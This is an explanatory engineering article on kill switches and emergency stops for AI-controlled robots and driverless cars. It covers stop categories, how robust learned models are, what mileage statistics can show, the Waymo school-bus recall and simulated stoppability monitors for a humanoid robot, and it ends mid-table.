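# Kill switches for AI failures in autonomous vehicles and robots

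## What a kill switch is asked to do in a machine run by AI

A kill switch is any manual or automatic means of halting a machine in an emergency. Factories have long fitted them to presses, conveyors and robot arms, usually as a red button on a yellow background. Engineers now also need them for driverless cars, warehouse carts and other machines whose behaviour comes partly from learned models, which are programs that developers shape by training on data instead of writing out every rule. The switch is still meant to stop a moving machine before it hurts someone, or at least to reduce the injury, but these machines fail differently from older ones, and this affects how much work remains after they stop. Shutting down an AI model in a data centre is a separate problem. A cart or a car has its motors and brakes in one place, while a powerful model runs across many computers with "no single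 plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

### From a misread object to an injury

Suppose that a driverless cart carries stock around a warehouse. A worker crouches beside a pallet in the aisle to pick up a dropped label, and the cart's vision model classifies the shape as a stack of boxes. Because boxes don't move by themselves, the software predicts no movement, and the planner chooses a path that passes 20 centimetres from the shape. The cart and its load weigh 500 kilograms and travel at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. The worker then stands up and steps backwards into the path, 1.5 metres ahead of the cart, which hits them one second later.

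A check for broken parts would find none here, because the camera, motors and brakes all work. The planner's path would also have been fine for boxes. One wrong label caused the failure because every later stage relied on it.

In its technical manual on industrial robots, the US workplace safety regulator OSHA lists unexpected movements among the causes of contact injuries and notes that a mobile robot can drive into a worker much as a vehicle can. OSHA also warns that robots with payloads as low as 3 kilograms can look harmless and still do very dangerous jobs.

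Two features of physical machines make this harder than an ordinary software error, and the first is time. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, points out that the robot's body and surroundings keep changing while the computer senses and calculates, so a sensible target can be out of date before the robot acts on it. The cart travels 15 centimetres during each tenth of a second of computation. Some robots hide the delay by carrying out actions they have already computed while they work out the next ones. This keeps the motion smooth, but their designers must then decide when a new observation should replace the old sequence.

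A robot also takes time to stop. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, divides this stopping time into reaction time, during which signals travel and relays switch, and the braking time that follows. In an example from its guide, single axes of a jointed arm at full load and full speed turn a further 17 to 63 degrees before they come to rest, depending on the axis, the arm's extension and the kind of stop. A tool two metres from the joint moves about 60 centimetres when the axis turns 17 degrees.

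The other feature is that nobody can undo the result, such as a collision, the way an operator can restore a corrupted file from a backup. Gao and colleagues add that a failure may leave the robot in a position where it cannot continue its original plan.

A stop that comes too late to prevent contact can still reduce the harm, because the energy of a moving mass grows with the square of its speed. The cart at 1.5 metres per second carries about 560 joules, roughly what a 57-kilogram sack has after falling one metre. If the brakes halve the speed before contact, about 140 joules remain. A kill switch often prevents only part of the harm, so any assessment of one should consider how much it prevents.

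### Where the learned models sit

Engineers usually describe the software and hardware that run such a machine as a control stack with four stages.

- **Sensing** turns raw measurements from cameras, laser range sensors, bumpers and joint encoders into an account of what is around the machine and how the machine itself is moving.
- **Prediction** estimates what will happen next, for instance where a pedestrian will be in three seconds.
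- **Planning** selects a path or an action in the light of that estimate.
- **Actuation** converts the plan into commands for motors, steering and brakes, and corrects them as measurements come back.

The stages form a loop: the machine's movement changes what the sensors measure next.

Learned models are most firmly established in sensing. In one system that Gao and colleagues describe, a model called Grounding DINO draws a box around the object that a written phrase refers to, and a second model, SAM, traces the object's outline within the box. Even a perfect outline may be poor evidence of the object's mass or its grip on the floor. Many driving systems also rely heavily on learned models for prediction, because people do not move according to rules that a programmer could list. The use of learned models in planning is more mixed, and the lowest level of actuation, where a controller holds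 a wheel at a given speed, often remains conventional engineering.

Newer designs merge the stages. An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into a path or driving commands. Its robot counterpart, the vision–language–action model, turns images and a written instruction into arm movements. Such a model may never produce a label like "boxes" that an engineer could look up afterwards. In the warehouse case, a cart with separate stages would leave a record of the wrong label if someone had arranged to store it, while an end-to-end cart might leave only the images and the path.

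A kill switch depends little on how the software arrives at its commands. The machine can drive itself only if its actuators have power, and the switch stops it by cutting that power or applying the brakes. Because the switch does not act on the software, it can work even when nobody understands what went wrong, but it also does not repair the fault.

### Emergency stops and protective stops

Machinery engineers distinguish two kinds of safety stop, and the everyday phrase "kill switch" covers both.

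An emergency stop, usually started by a person, overrides all other commands and stays in force until someone deliberately resets it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on the subject, defines it as a function that a single human action sets off to avert or reduce a hazard to people, the machine or the work in progress. It must be available at all times and in every operating mode, and must not interfere with other protective functions, such as those that release a trapped person or put out a fire. Under the standard, whoever presses the button should not have to think about what the stop will do, so the designer must choose beforehand a way of stopping that adds no new hazard.

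A protective stop halts a machine automatically when a safety sensor or monitor triggers it, and work can resume once the hazard has gone. The robot standard's definition, reproduced in the OPC Foundation's *Terms*, adds that the robot keeps its place in the program to make restarting easier. A typical trigger is a presence sensor at the edge of a robot's working area. *Robot stopping functions*, a chapter of a robot arm's safety manual, describes wiring such a sensor to a safety input on the controller so that the arm halts when someone walks in.

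The warehouse case shows why a machine needs both. An emergency stop button would have helped the worker only if somebody had seen the danger, understood it and reached the button, all within about a second. Under European Commission guidance, buttons should be clearly visible and quick to reach because a split-second reaction could be crucial, but even a well-placed button cannot help a person whose back is turned. A scanner that halts the cart whenever anything comes within a set distance has a better chance of protecting the worker, and it does not need to tell a person from a stack of boxes.

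The reliability requirements reflect this division of labour. According to a summary by IBF Solutions, a machinery-compliance firm, the 2025 standard for complete robot installations requires both stops and sets a default safety integrity level of 1 for the emergency stop and 2 for the protective stop. The level grades how rarely a safety function may fail and how carefully engineers must develop it. The protective stop has the stricter level because it guards people every day, while the emergency stop is there for whatever the other safeguards miss. ISO accordingly forbids designers to use an emergency stop as a substitute for safeguards.

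These definitions come from factories. ISO's *Robotics*, the current standard for industrial robots, applies to workplaces closed to the public and excludes service robots, consumer products and the travel of mobile platforms. The vocabulary also works for a delivery robot on a pavement, but the assumptions behind it, that the people nearby are trained adults and that a button is within reach, may not hold there.

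### Three ways of stopping

Either kind of stop can bring a machine to rest in more than one way. The machinery standards distinguish three stop categories by what happens to the power.

| Stop category | What happens | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The switch cuts power to the motors at once; friction or a mechanical brake does the rest | An electric lawnmower when the user lets go of the handle |
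| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, and then the power goes off | A gym treadmill that slows its belt smoothly before switching off the drive |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control and keep their power at standstill | A self-balancing scooter waiting upright at a kerb |

Category 0 requires the least of the machine, and for some machines, but not all, it is the safest stop. The *Glossary* of Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, warns that in a category 0 stop each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may swing away from its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path while it slows. Category 0 is also less predictable over a machine's life. DGUV notes that the temperature, wear and dirtiness of the brakes affect a category 0 stop, whereas in category 1 the motors slow the arm and the brakes only hold it afterwards.

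A Category 1 stop depends on the drive working until the braking ends. Designers can limit that dependence with a timer. *Glossaries*, another manual's list of terms, describes a robot arm whose power goes off after one second or when the arm stands still.

Emergency stops generally use category 0 or 1. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), the earlier edition of the emergency-stop standard, explicitly requires one of the two, chosen by risk assessment. Both categories end with the motors unable to move anything. After a category 2 stop, the motors keep their power and only the control system holds the machine still. If someone pressed the button because of a fault in that control system, a wrong command could move the machine again while a person is leaning into it. Category 2 is easier to accept for a protective stop, because the usual reason for one is that a person is in the wrong place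 while the controller is working properly, and work can restart sooner if the motors stay powered.

Commercial robots follow this pattern. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* lists two settings for the emergency stop on one of the company's arms, "safe torque off" and "safe stop 1". The protective stop adds a third, "safe stop 2". SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* equates the three with categories 0, 1 and 2, respectively.

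Even a category 0 stop need not switch everything off. ISO says that magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece magnetically while a machine cuts or grinds it, may have to keep running through an emergency stop. If a chuck lost power along with the motor, it could release a piece of metal that was still spinning.

In automated vehicles, a minimal risk manoeuvre is what the vehicle does to bring itself to a stop when it cannot continue driving safely, such as braking in its lane or pulling on to the hard shoulder. The minimal risk condition is the stopped state the manoeuvre is meant to reach. "Minimal" means the least risk available at that moment, which may still be considerable, as it is for a car stopped in a motorway lane.

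### Halting, holding and correcting

People use the term "kill switch" for three different jobs: halting the machine, keeping it halted, and removing the cause of the failure. A stop halts the machine and can keep it halted, but it does not remove the cause.

A kill switch also has to keep the machine stopped, because a machine that restarts unexpectedly may be more dangerous than one that never stopped, since people will have walked up to it. ISO therefore requires an emergency stop to stay in force until a person resets it by hand, and to block every start command in the meantime. The reset must not start the machine, only allow someone to start it with a separate command. ISO does not count the emergency stop as protection against unexpected start-up, so a technician who climbs inside needs another way to isolate the power. A protective stop is less strict about restarting, because it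 is meant to let work continue once the person has left.

Suppose a colleague did reach the cart's button in time. The cart has stopped and the worker is unhurt, but the vision model is unchanged. Gao and colleagues distinguish execution from training: while a robot is working, new observations can change its estimates and its next action, but the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, can stay the same. Pressing the button does not change them, so once somebody resets the cart and starts it, another worker crouching in the same light may well get the same label.

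The stop also does not identify the cause of a failure. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have had an old estimate of the cup's position, chosen a poor grip or moved too late, and telling these apart takes evidence from each component. The cause was often easier to find in older machinery. Some conveyors have an emergency stop that people trigger by pulling a rope, and under ISO's 2006 edition the operator inspects the whole length of the rope for the reason before resetting the stop. That inspection would reveal a jammed crate or a trapped sleeve, but it would not show that an AI had misclassified a crouching worker, because the worker would have stood up by then.

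The stop gives people time to look for the fault while the machine does no further damage. Correcting a learned model generally means collecting examples, retraining the model, and testing the new version before installing it, which may take far longer than anyone wants to leave a cart idle. Until then, the operator can keep the cart halted or run it with the fault. Any other carts in the building that use the same model have the same fault, and stopping one cart does not stop the others.

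## Judging how much of the machine's behaviour can be predicted

How reliable a kill switch has to be depends on how often the machine will need it. Engineers can estimate that fairly well for a relay, an electrically operated switch, because its contacts can weld together, fail to close or close late, and not much else can go wrong. They can list these faults, work out what each would do to the machine, and wire two relays in series so that one welded contact does not keep the motor running.

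Nobody can list a learned model's responses to every possible input. Even a small colour image, 256 pixels square, consists of 196,608 numbers, and the model has some response to every combination of their values. Training sets those responses using a tiny sample of the combinations. Developers learn how the model responds to the rest through testing or accidents.

### Where the surprises come from

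Rare situations, such as a worker crouching beside a pallet, cause trouble because they may hardly appear in the training examples, which come mostly from ordinary days. Each is unlikely, but there are many of them, and a large fleet keeps meeting them. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so its cars would meet a once-in-a-million-miles event about four times a week.

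An input can also differ from the training data in a way that nobody thought to check. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a March 2023 crash in which a driverless Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. Cruise attributed the crash to a model that had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The car's lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, had detected the bus correctly, but the model rejected the lidar data. The crash therefore also depended on how the two modules interacted, and testing the lidar alone or the model on ordinary buses would not have revealed the problem.

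Small changes in the input can also change the machine's behaviour. Cummings notes that a self-driving car can handle a familiar road differently at another time of day, possibly because the sun is at a different angle. She also describes phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints of phantom braking in two Tesla models. Engineers had not anticipated the problem, and its cause was still unknown when she wrote.

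Software updates can introduce new kinds of faults, whereas a replacement relay of the same type has the same possible faults as the old one. Retraining a model changes parameters that it uses in many situations, so an update intended to improve driving near buses may also alter driving near bicycles. Performance can also get worse without an update, because the model's surroundings change. Cummings gives the example of a fleet whose bus detection may get worse when it moves to a city with different buses.

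### What small changes do to a robot

Researchers can measure this sensitivity by changing one thing and repeating the task. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *LIBERO-Plus* with ten vision–language–action models and close variants. They started from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as moving a bowl onto a plate, on which several of the models succeed more than 95% of the time. They then altered one of seven things, including the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position and the lighting, without changing the job. From these tests they built a public benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a newer model's results on that benchmark, so the last row below is only roughly comparable with the others.

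| Model | Unaltered tasks | Camera moved | Different starting position | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% |
| *ΔWAM* | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 86.8% |

A model's score in the first column is a poor predictor of its scores in the others. π0 and OpenVLA-OFT differ by 3 points on the unaltered tasks and by 44 when the camera moves. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), which tested six openly available models, likewise found that a model's rank on clean tasks did not reliably indicate its robustness.

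Some of the apparent robustness also came from models not using their instructions. Rewording the instructions did comparatively little damage, but when Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. An engineer who had tested only the rewording would have wrongly expected the robot to follow a new order.

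Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, but only some were, such as turning the camera by 2 to 10 degrees. Others moved it up to 75 degrees around the scene or doubled its distance, which is much more than bumping a tripod would usually do. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested changes closer to an everyday accident on a real robot arm. They trained π0.5, the successor to π0, on 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks, ranging from dropping a lemon into a basket to sliding a slice of toast into a toaster. Then they moved the camera's tripod, shifted the table and camera together by 10 centimetres relative to the arm, or did both. They ran 80 trials in each condition.

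The robot succeeded in 92.5% of trials when nothing was moved, 60% when the camera was moved, 40% when the table was shifted and 30% when both were. In the toast task, the robot reached for the slot's old position in almost every trial after the table was moved. Its training had built in one fixed relation between the camera and the arm's base. Turning the camera just 5 degrees moves the target by 21 pixels in a 256-pixel image.

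Combined changes are harder to judge. If the two changes in this experiment acted independently, the success rate with both would be about 26%. Li and colleagues measured 30%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But Fei and colleagues, who ran 2,000 simulated trials for each pair of changes, found that pairs generally reduced success more than they would have if the changes acted independently. An engineer who tests each change alone can therefore be too optimistic about how the machine will handle them together.

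People and objects also move while a robot is working. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran 8,000 simulated cases twice for each of fourteen models. The robot's actions were identical in both runs until the gripper came near its target. The researchers then changed one thing in one of the runs, such as moving the target, shifting the camera or inserting an obstacle. Success fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Depending on the model, 20.8% to 56.1% of the cases it had solved without the change became failures. This happened partly because robots often finish movements they had already planned. The researchers varied how often the robot looked at its surroundings in four of the models, but no setting eliminated the drop in success.

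An unchanged success rate can hide changes in individual cases. In one test from *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), which examines household tasks, a robot model succeeded in 59 of 80 simulated runs both before and after a slight turn of the camera, but eight runs had different outcomes, four in each direction. The overall rate is therefore little help in predicting whether the robot will fail in a particular kitchen.

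Newer models are much more robust to camera and lighting changes. *E0.5* (2026) reports 84.4% success under the benchmark's camera changes and 98.5% under its lighting changes, compared with 15.8% and 79.6% for π0 about a year earlier. In *M-WAM* (2026), raising the simulated cameras by 5 centimetres lowered the comparison models' scores by 39 to 57 points and the new model's by only 6.6, although its developers also recalculated the camera calibration after the move. Weak points still vary from model to model, as the table's last row illustrates, so each new model needs its own tests.

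All these experiments count unfinished tasks, not injuries. A robot that misses a toaster can hurt someone only if a hand is in the way, and Li and colleagues ran every model with the same speed limits, workspace boundaries and emergency-stop conditions. The results are evidence about how well developers can foresee a machine's movements, but they don't measure how often it would hurt people.

### How many miles would be enough

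A developer who cannot list the failures can still try to show that they are rare by running the machine and counting. Suppose that a car has a probability *p* of failing in any one mile, and that it drives *n* miles without a failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*pn*). To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this probability to 5%:

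e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* failure-free miles, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 470 million miles.

That example is close to the death rate on American roads. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, used the 2013 figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million failure-free miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20%, instead of only setting an upper limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs about 96 deaths.

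Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It also reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is roughly 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The same mileage supports a much weaker conclusion about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. Even with no deaths recorded, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the human average. Waymo says it has too few miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes and doesn't publish one. It does report 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than expected from human drivers,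 about three instead of 58.

Waymo itself states most of the comparison's limits. The comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways, in five areas that get little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also noted that the cars are restricted to urban roads mapped in advance. In an independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, identified 64 driverless crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that this was 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers had, and that Waymo did worse than human drivers in only one of four markets, Austin. The study's data end in 2024. Waymo's later figures for Austin, which count only crashes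 with injuries, show 84% fewer than for human drivers.

### The software changed along the way

The 3/*n* calculation assumes that the same machine drove all *n* miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cautions that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the technology on the road today may differ from the technology that drove much of the recorded mileage (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*).

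Waymo (2026) put its total at just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so it drove about 51 million of the 271 million miles in the following three months. If an update at the start of April had changed the driving so much that the older miles no longer counted, 51 million miles without a death would only show that the death rate was below about 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human average. Driving another 300 million miles at 4 million a week would take 75 weeks, and the company would be unlikely to leave its software unchanged for that long.

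At least some of the miles driven on older software are still useful evidence, because an update often leaves most of the driving unchanged. Waymo pools miles across its releases, arguing that smaller groups of miles give less statistical power and that recent driving makes up a growing share of the total. It also points out that safety researchers routinely pool data on automatic braking systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the average benefit of the service so far, which was Waymo's aim, but it gives weaker evidence about the release that a car installed last night.

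How much confidence the old miles justify depends on what else the developer knows. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list from a researcher who has reworked the RAND calculation, objects that the calculation treats a car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. Developers also have design reviews and tests, and safe miles add to the confidence that these already justify. But the researcher also writes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. A developer who overestimated the car's safety at the start may need a very long record of safe driving before that confidence is justified.

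### A good average and a repeated failure

Suppose a certain road layout turns up once in 10 million miles, and a car injures somebody every time it meets that layout. This adds 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77, still about 80% below the human figure. A fault that always causes harm in one rare situation can therefore go unnoticed in a low average crash rate.

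A crash count may completely miss a fault that seldom causes a collision. In the autumn of 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company had identified a software issue that could make a car slow or stop for the bus and then carry on. It updated the software again on 17 November and said it believed its cars now handled this situation better than human drivers.

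On 10 December Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later listed further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, and Education Week (2026) reports that the district's total had reached 23 by late that month. The board's notice does not determine the probable cause, so some of these incidents may not be software faults. Officials cited by the trade magazine School Bus Fleet said human drivers committed the vast majority of Austin's thousands of violations for passing stopped buses that school year.

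Waymo may still have been right that its cars passed fewer buses than people do. But the failure kept recurring after the company studied it and released updates, even while its injury statistics remained very good. The construction closures that led California to bar its cars from freeways in November 2026 fit the same pattern. Human drivers make many different kinds of mistakes, whereas every car with the same software may repeat the same one, and an overall crash rate does not distinguish repeated mistakes from varied ones.

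### The case for prediction

Many engineers would answer, with good reason, that counting miles is the least efficient way to learn about a machine, and that developers can foresee a large part of what goes wrong. The rate of a particular failure is how often a situation arises multiplied by how often the machine fails in it. Road driving measures both at once, which takes a very long time when the situation is rare, whereas a simulator can produce the situation on demand.

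If a road layout turns up once in 10 million miles, a developer can simulate it 3,000 times with different speeds, weather and traffic. If the car handles every run correctly, the 3/*n* rule puts its failure rate on that layout below 1 in 1,000 encounters, or 1 in 10 billion miles. Demonstrating that on real roads would take 30 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other methods, and GlobalSpec's report on their study lists simulators, scenario testing, accelerated testing, mathematical modelling and pilot studies.

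The robot experiments also support this view. Once Li and colleagues knew that a shifted table made the arm miss, they could use geometry to explain where it would reach. Their correction estimates the shift from a single image with depth measurements. Combined with some extra training, it raised average success under the three changes from 43% to 80%. Fei and colleagues retrained a model on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes, and its success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. *RoboLab* (2026) used simulation to find which changes matter. The models it tested coped with large changes in lighting but often needed the robot's wrist camera to stay very close to its usual position. An installer who knows this can bolt the camera down and check its position every morning.

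Limiting a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work, prevents other failures. A car that never operates in snow cannot misjudge a snowy road. The warehouse operator could keep the cart out of aisles where people pick stock, or cap its speed there at 0.5 metres per second, where it has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 1.5 metres per second. The operator can take either measure without predicting how the vision model will classify a crouching worker.

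Waymo combines these methods. It tests each new release against acceptance criteria before putting it on the road, and it has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The low injury rate since then is good evidence that this preparation works.

All the Chandler crashes happened to human drivers, though, so they reveal little about mistakes that only a learned model would make. Scenario testing in general has the same gap, because the 3,000 simulated runs are informative only if somebody thought of the layout and the simulator reproduces whatever causes the car to make a mistake. Cruise could have tested articulated buses cheaply had anyone expected them to be a problem. Retraining also helps mainly with the situations it covers. In the experiment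 by Fei and colleagues, success from a changed starting position rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. In Austin, Waymo knew exactly which situation to test.

### What is left for the stop

Prediction, then, can remove much of the ordinary risk, and the Waymo record suggests that it can remove most of it. What remains includes situations that nobody listed and faults that survived a correction. Testing can put an upper limit on how often these occur, and that limit determines how reliable the stop must be:

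rate of harm = rate of dangerous failures × chance that the stop fails to prevent the harm.

Suppose that the warehouse carts have run for 30,000 hours without mistaking a person for an object in a way that would have caused an injury. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of such mistakes is below 1 in 10,000 hours. Testing can't rule out a rate just under that limit, so if the operator will accept no more than one injury in 10 million hours, the stop must prevent harm in at least 999 of every 1,000 cases.

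After a software update, the operator may decide that only the 3,000 hours since then are relevant. The limit on dangerous mistakes rises to 1 in 1,000 hours, so the stop must now fail no more than once in 10,000 cases. The model may well have improved, but the operator has less evidence about it and must rely more on the stop.

A stop cannot prevent all of the remaining harm. Of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, a group that includes cars struck from behind. Braking does not protect a car from the vehicle following it and may even cause the collision, so failures that a stop cannot help with have to be prevented another way. The calculation also assumes that the stop works equally well when the model is wrong. If the cart braked only when the vision model recognised a person, a failure to recognise someone would both create the danger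 and disable the stop.

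## Choosing a state that is safe to stop in

Engineers have to decide what counts as "stopped" for a machine before they work out how quickly it must stop. A warehouse cart can stop almost anywhere on a flat floor without doing further harm, but a walking robot can't stop in mid-stride, and a car that halts in a motorway lane may be in more danger than it was while moving.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, give a definition for automated vehicles that also suits other machines. An emergency manoeuvre is valid if there is some finite time *K* such that

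- the machine is in a safe state at every moment up to *K*, and
- it is in a minimal risk condition at every moment from *K* onwards.

The first condition excludes a manoeuvre that hurts somebody on the way to a good stopping place. The second excludes a stopping state that the machine cannot maintain, such as a drone hovering on a nearly empty battery. The designer still has to decide which states count as safe, which is harder than it seems.

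### When the power simply goes off

| Machine | If the power goes off | Stopped state to aim for | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed robot arm | Brakes close and hold the joints | At rest where it is | The brakes |
| Humanoid robot | It falls over | Standing on both feet | Motors, balance sensors and a controller |
| Drone with rotors | It drops | Landed on clear ground | Motors, battery, stabilising sensors and some knowledge of the ground below |
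| Car | It rolls on | Braked, where traffic is least likely to hit it | Brakes, and usually steering and some sensing |

The fixed arm is the easy case because no computer has to do anything to keep it up. Its base is bolted down, and springs typically close its brakes when the power goes off. The arm may still swing off its path while it slows, and a gripper that needs power may drop its load. If the arm has pinned somebody against a table, the brakes will keep them pinned, so rescuers need a way to release the arm.

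A humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Its feet can push on the floor but can't pull on it, so they can't keep it from falling once it tips too far. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* that a sudden loss of power makes the robot fall, and that it may then hit an object or a person.

A drone has even fewer safe ways to stop. If a 1.5-kilogram drone loses power 50 metres up, it reaches the ground in a little over three seconds with up to about 740 joules, more than the 560 joules of the loaded warehouse cart. Hovering gives the operator time to think but drains the battery, so the drone eventually has to land. Some research systems prepare a fallback in advance. Zheng and colleagues describe a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that flies a path only if the software has verified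 a backup manoeuvre from it.

A car that loses only its drive power can roll for several hundred metres on a level road. If the same failure also disables the computers and the powered brakes and steering, a robotaxi with no one in the driver's seat will roll uncontrolled. Manufacturers therefore duplicate critical parts. Zheng and colleagues give the example of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which has redundant braking and steering.

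So three of these four machines can stop safely only if part of the machine still works, and that part may be the one that has failed.

### Stopping a humanoid without knocking it over

Sun and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, studied when a humanoid robot can safely make an emergency stop during ordinary work. Their robot, a Unitree G1 with 29 degrees of freedom, picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and released it. They trained a fallback controller, a separate program that takes over from the main one and brings the robot to a stopped state. The stopped state was an upright stance with both feet on the ground and the arms in a set position.

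They express the question as a probability. If the stop begins when the robot is in state *x*, which covers things like its joint positions, speeds and location, then

V(*x*) = Pr(the robot reaches the stance within the time limit, with no fall, forbidden collision or joint-limit violation on the way).

A state counts as stoppable if V(*x*) is at least some threshold α. V(*x*) depends on the fallback controller as well as the robot, so a better controller would make more states stoppable with the same motors.

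Nobody can calculate V exactly for a machine with so many joints and such changeable contact with the floor. Measuring it on hardware would mean crashing a robot again and again, and an engineer can't simply place a real robot halfway through a stride. The researchers used simulated stops instead:

1. They ran the normal task and recorded the robot's state at many moments.
2. They loaded a recorded state into a simulator and started the fallback controller from there.
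3. They labelled the state safe if the simulated robot reached the stance without incident, and unsafe if it fell or hit anything.
4. They trained a neural network to predict the label from the state alone.

The trained network is a runtime monitor, software that checks the machine while it operates. It can estimate many times a second whether a stop would succeed, without simulating one.

Each label is a yes or no from a single simulated stop, but the network can learn a probability from many of them. If stops from 80 of 100 nearly identical states end well, predicting 0.8 for those states gives the lowest training error. Sun and colleagues weight the labels to compensate for unsafe states being rarer. This shifts the network's output away from the true probability, so engineers can't read the threshold as a success rate and have to choose it by testing.

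Most moments in a run are easy to classify and add little to training. The researchers therefore trained a first monitor on three runs and found where its errors were largest. They then added three runs at a time, sampling many states from the difficult stretches and few from the rest, and retrained the monitor each time. In simulation, after 54 runs and 7,339 labels, it recognised 87.9% of unsafe states. A monitor trained on about as many labels, spread evenly over 30 runs, recognised 78.3%. Sampling all 54 runs evenly raised the figure to 89.2% but required 12,564 labels.

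### What the monitor caught and what it missed

For the physical robot, the researchers trained a monitor on 33 real runs and tested it on five runs not used in training. It correctly classified 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones.

These labels also came from simulated stops. The team recorded the real robot's movements, replayed them in the simulator and carried out the emergency stops there. An augmented-reality headset overlaid the virtual surroundings on the real robot so it did not have to hit real objects. The 94.1% therefore measures agreement with the simulator about a real robot's states, not how often a real G1 would have stayed on its feet.

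Even so, about 35% of the states sampled evenly from the real runs of this ordinary task were unsafe, meaning that a simulated stop from them would end in a collision or a fall. In the simulated runs, the typical problem was that the upper body hit something on its way to the stance while the legs stayed still. The fallback controller had learned to reach the stance from any position but had no information about the surroundings. The danger was greatest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, which is also when a person might be standing at the same conveyor.

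At these rates, if 350 of 1,000 states were unsafe, the monitor would flag 329 of them and miss 21. It would also flag 195 of the 650 safe states, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. Successive states are similar, so several alarms could belong to the same stop, but a robot that halted at every alarm would probably still get little done.

Sun and colleagues consider the caution desirable because a missed danger does much more harm than a needless stop. That is reasonable, but the caution makes it hard to judge how much their sampling method helped on the real robot. With about the same number of labels, sampling evenly gave 88.7% on unsafe states and 82.2% on safe ones, a higher average than the new method's. The new method may mainly have produced a more cautious monitor, which engineers can also get by moving the threshold.

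The effect of the threshold is clear from a simulation test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe states:

| Threshold | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 62.05% | 99.38% |
| 0.51 | 88.32% | 96.46% |
| 0.53 | 93.58% | 94.05% |
| 0.57 | 98.86% | 81.52% |

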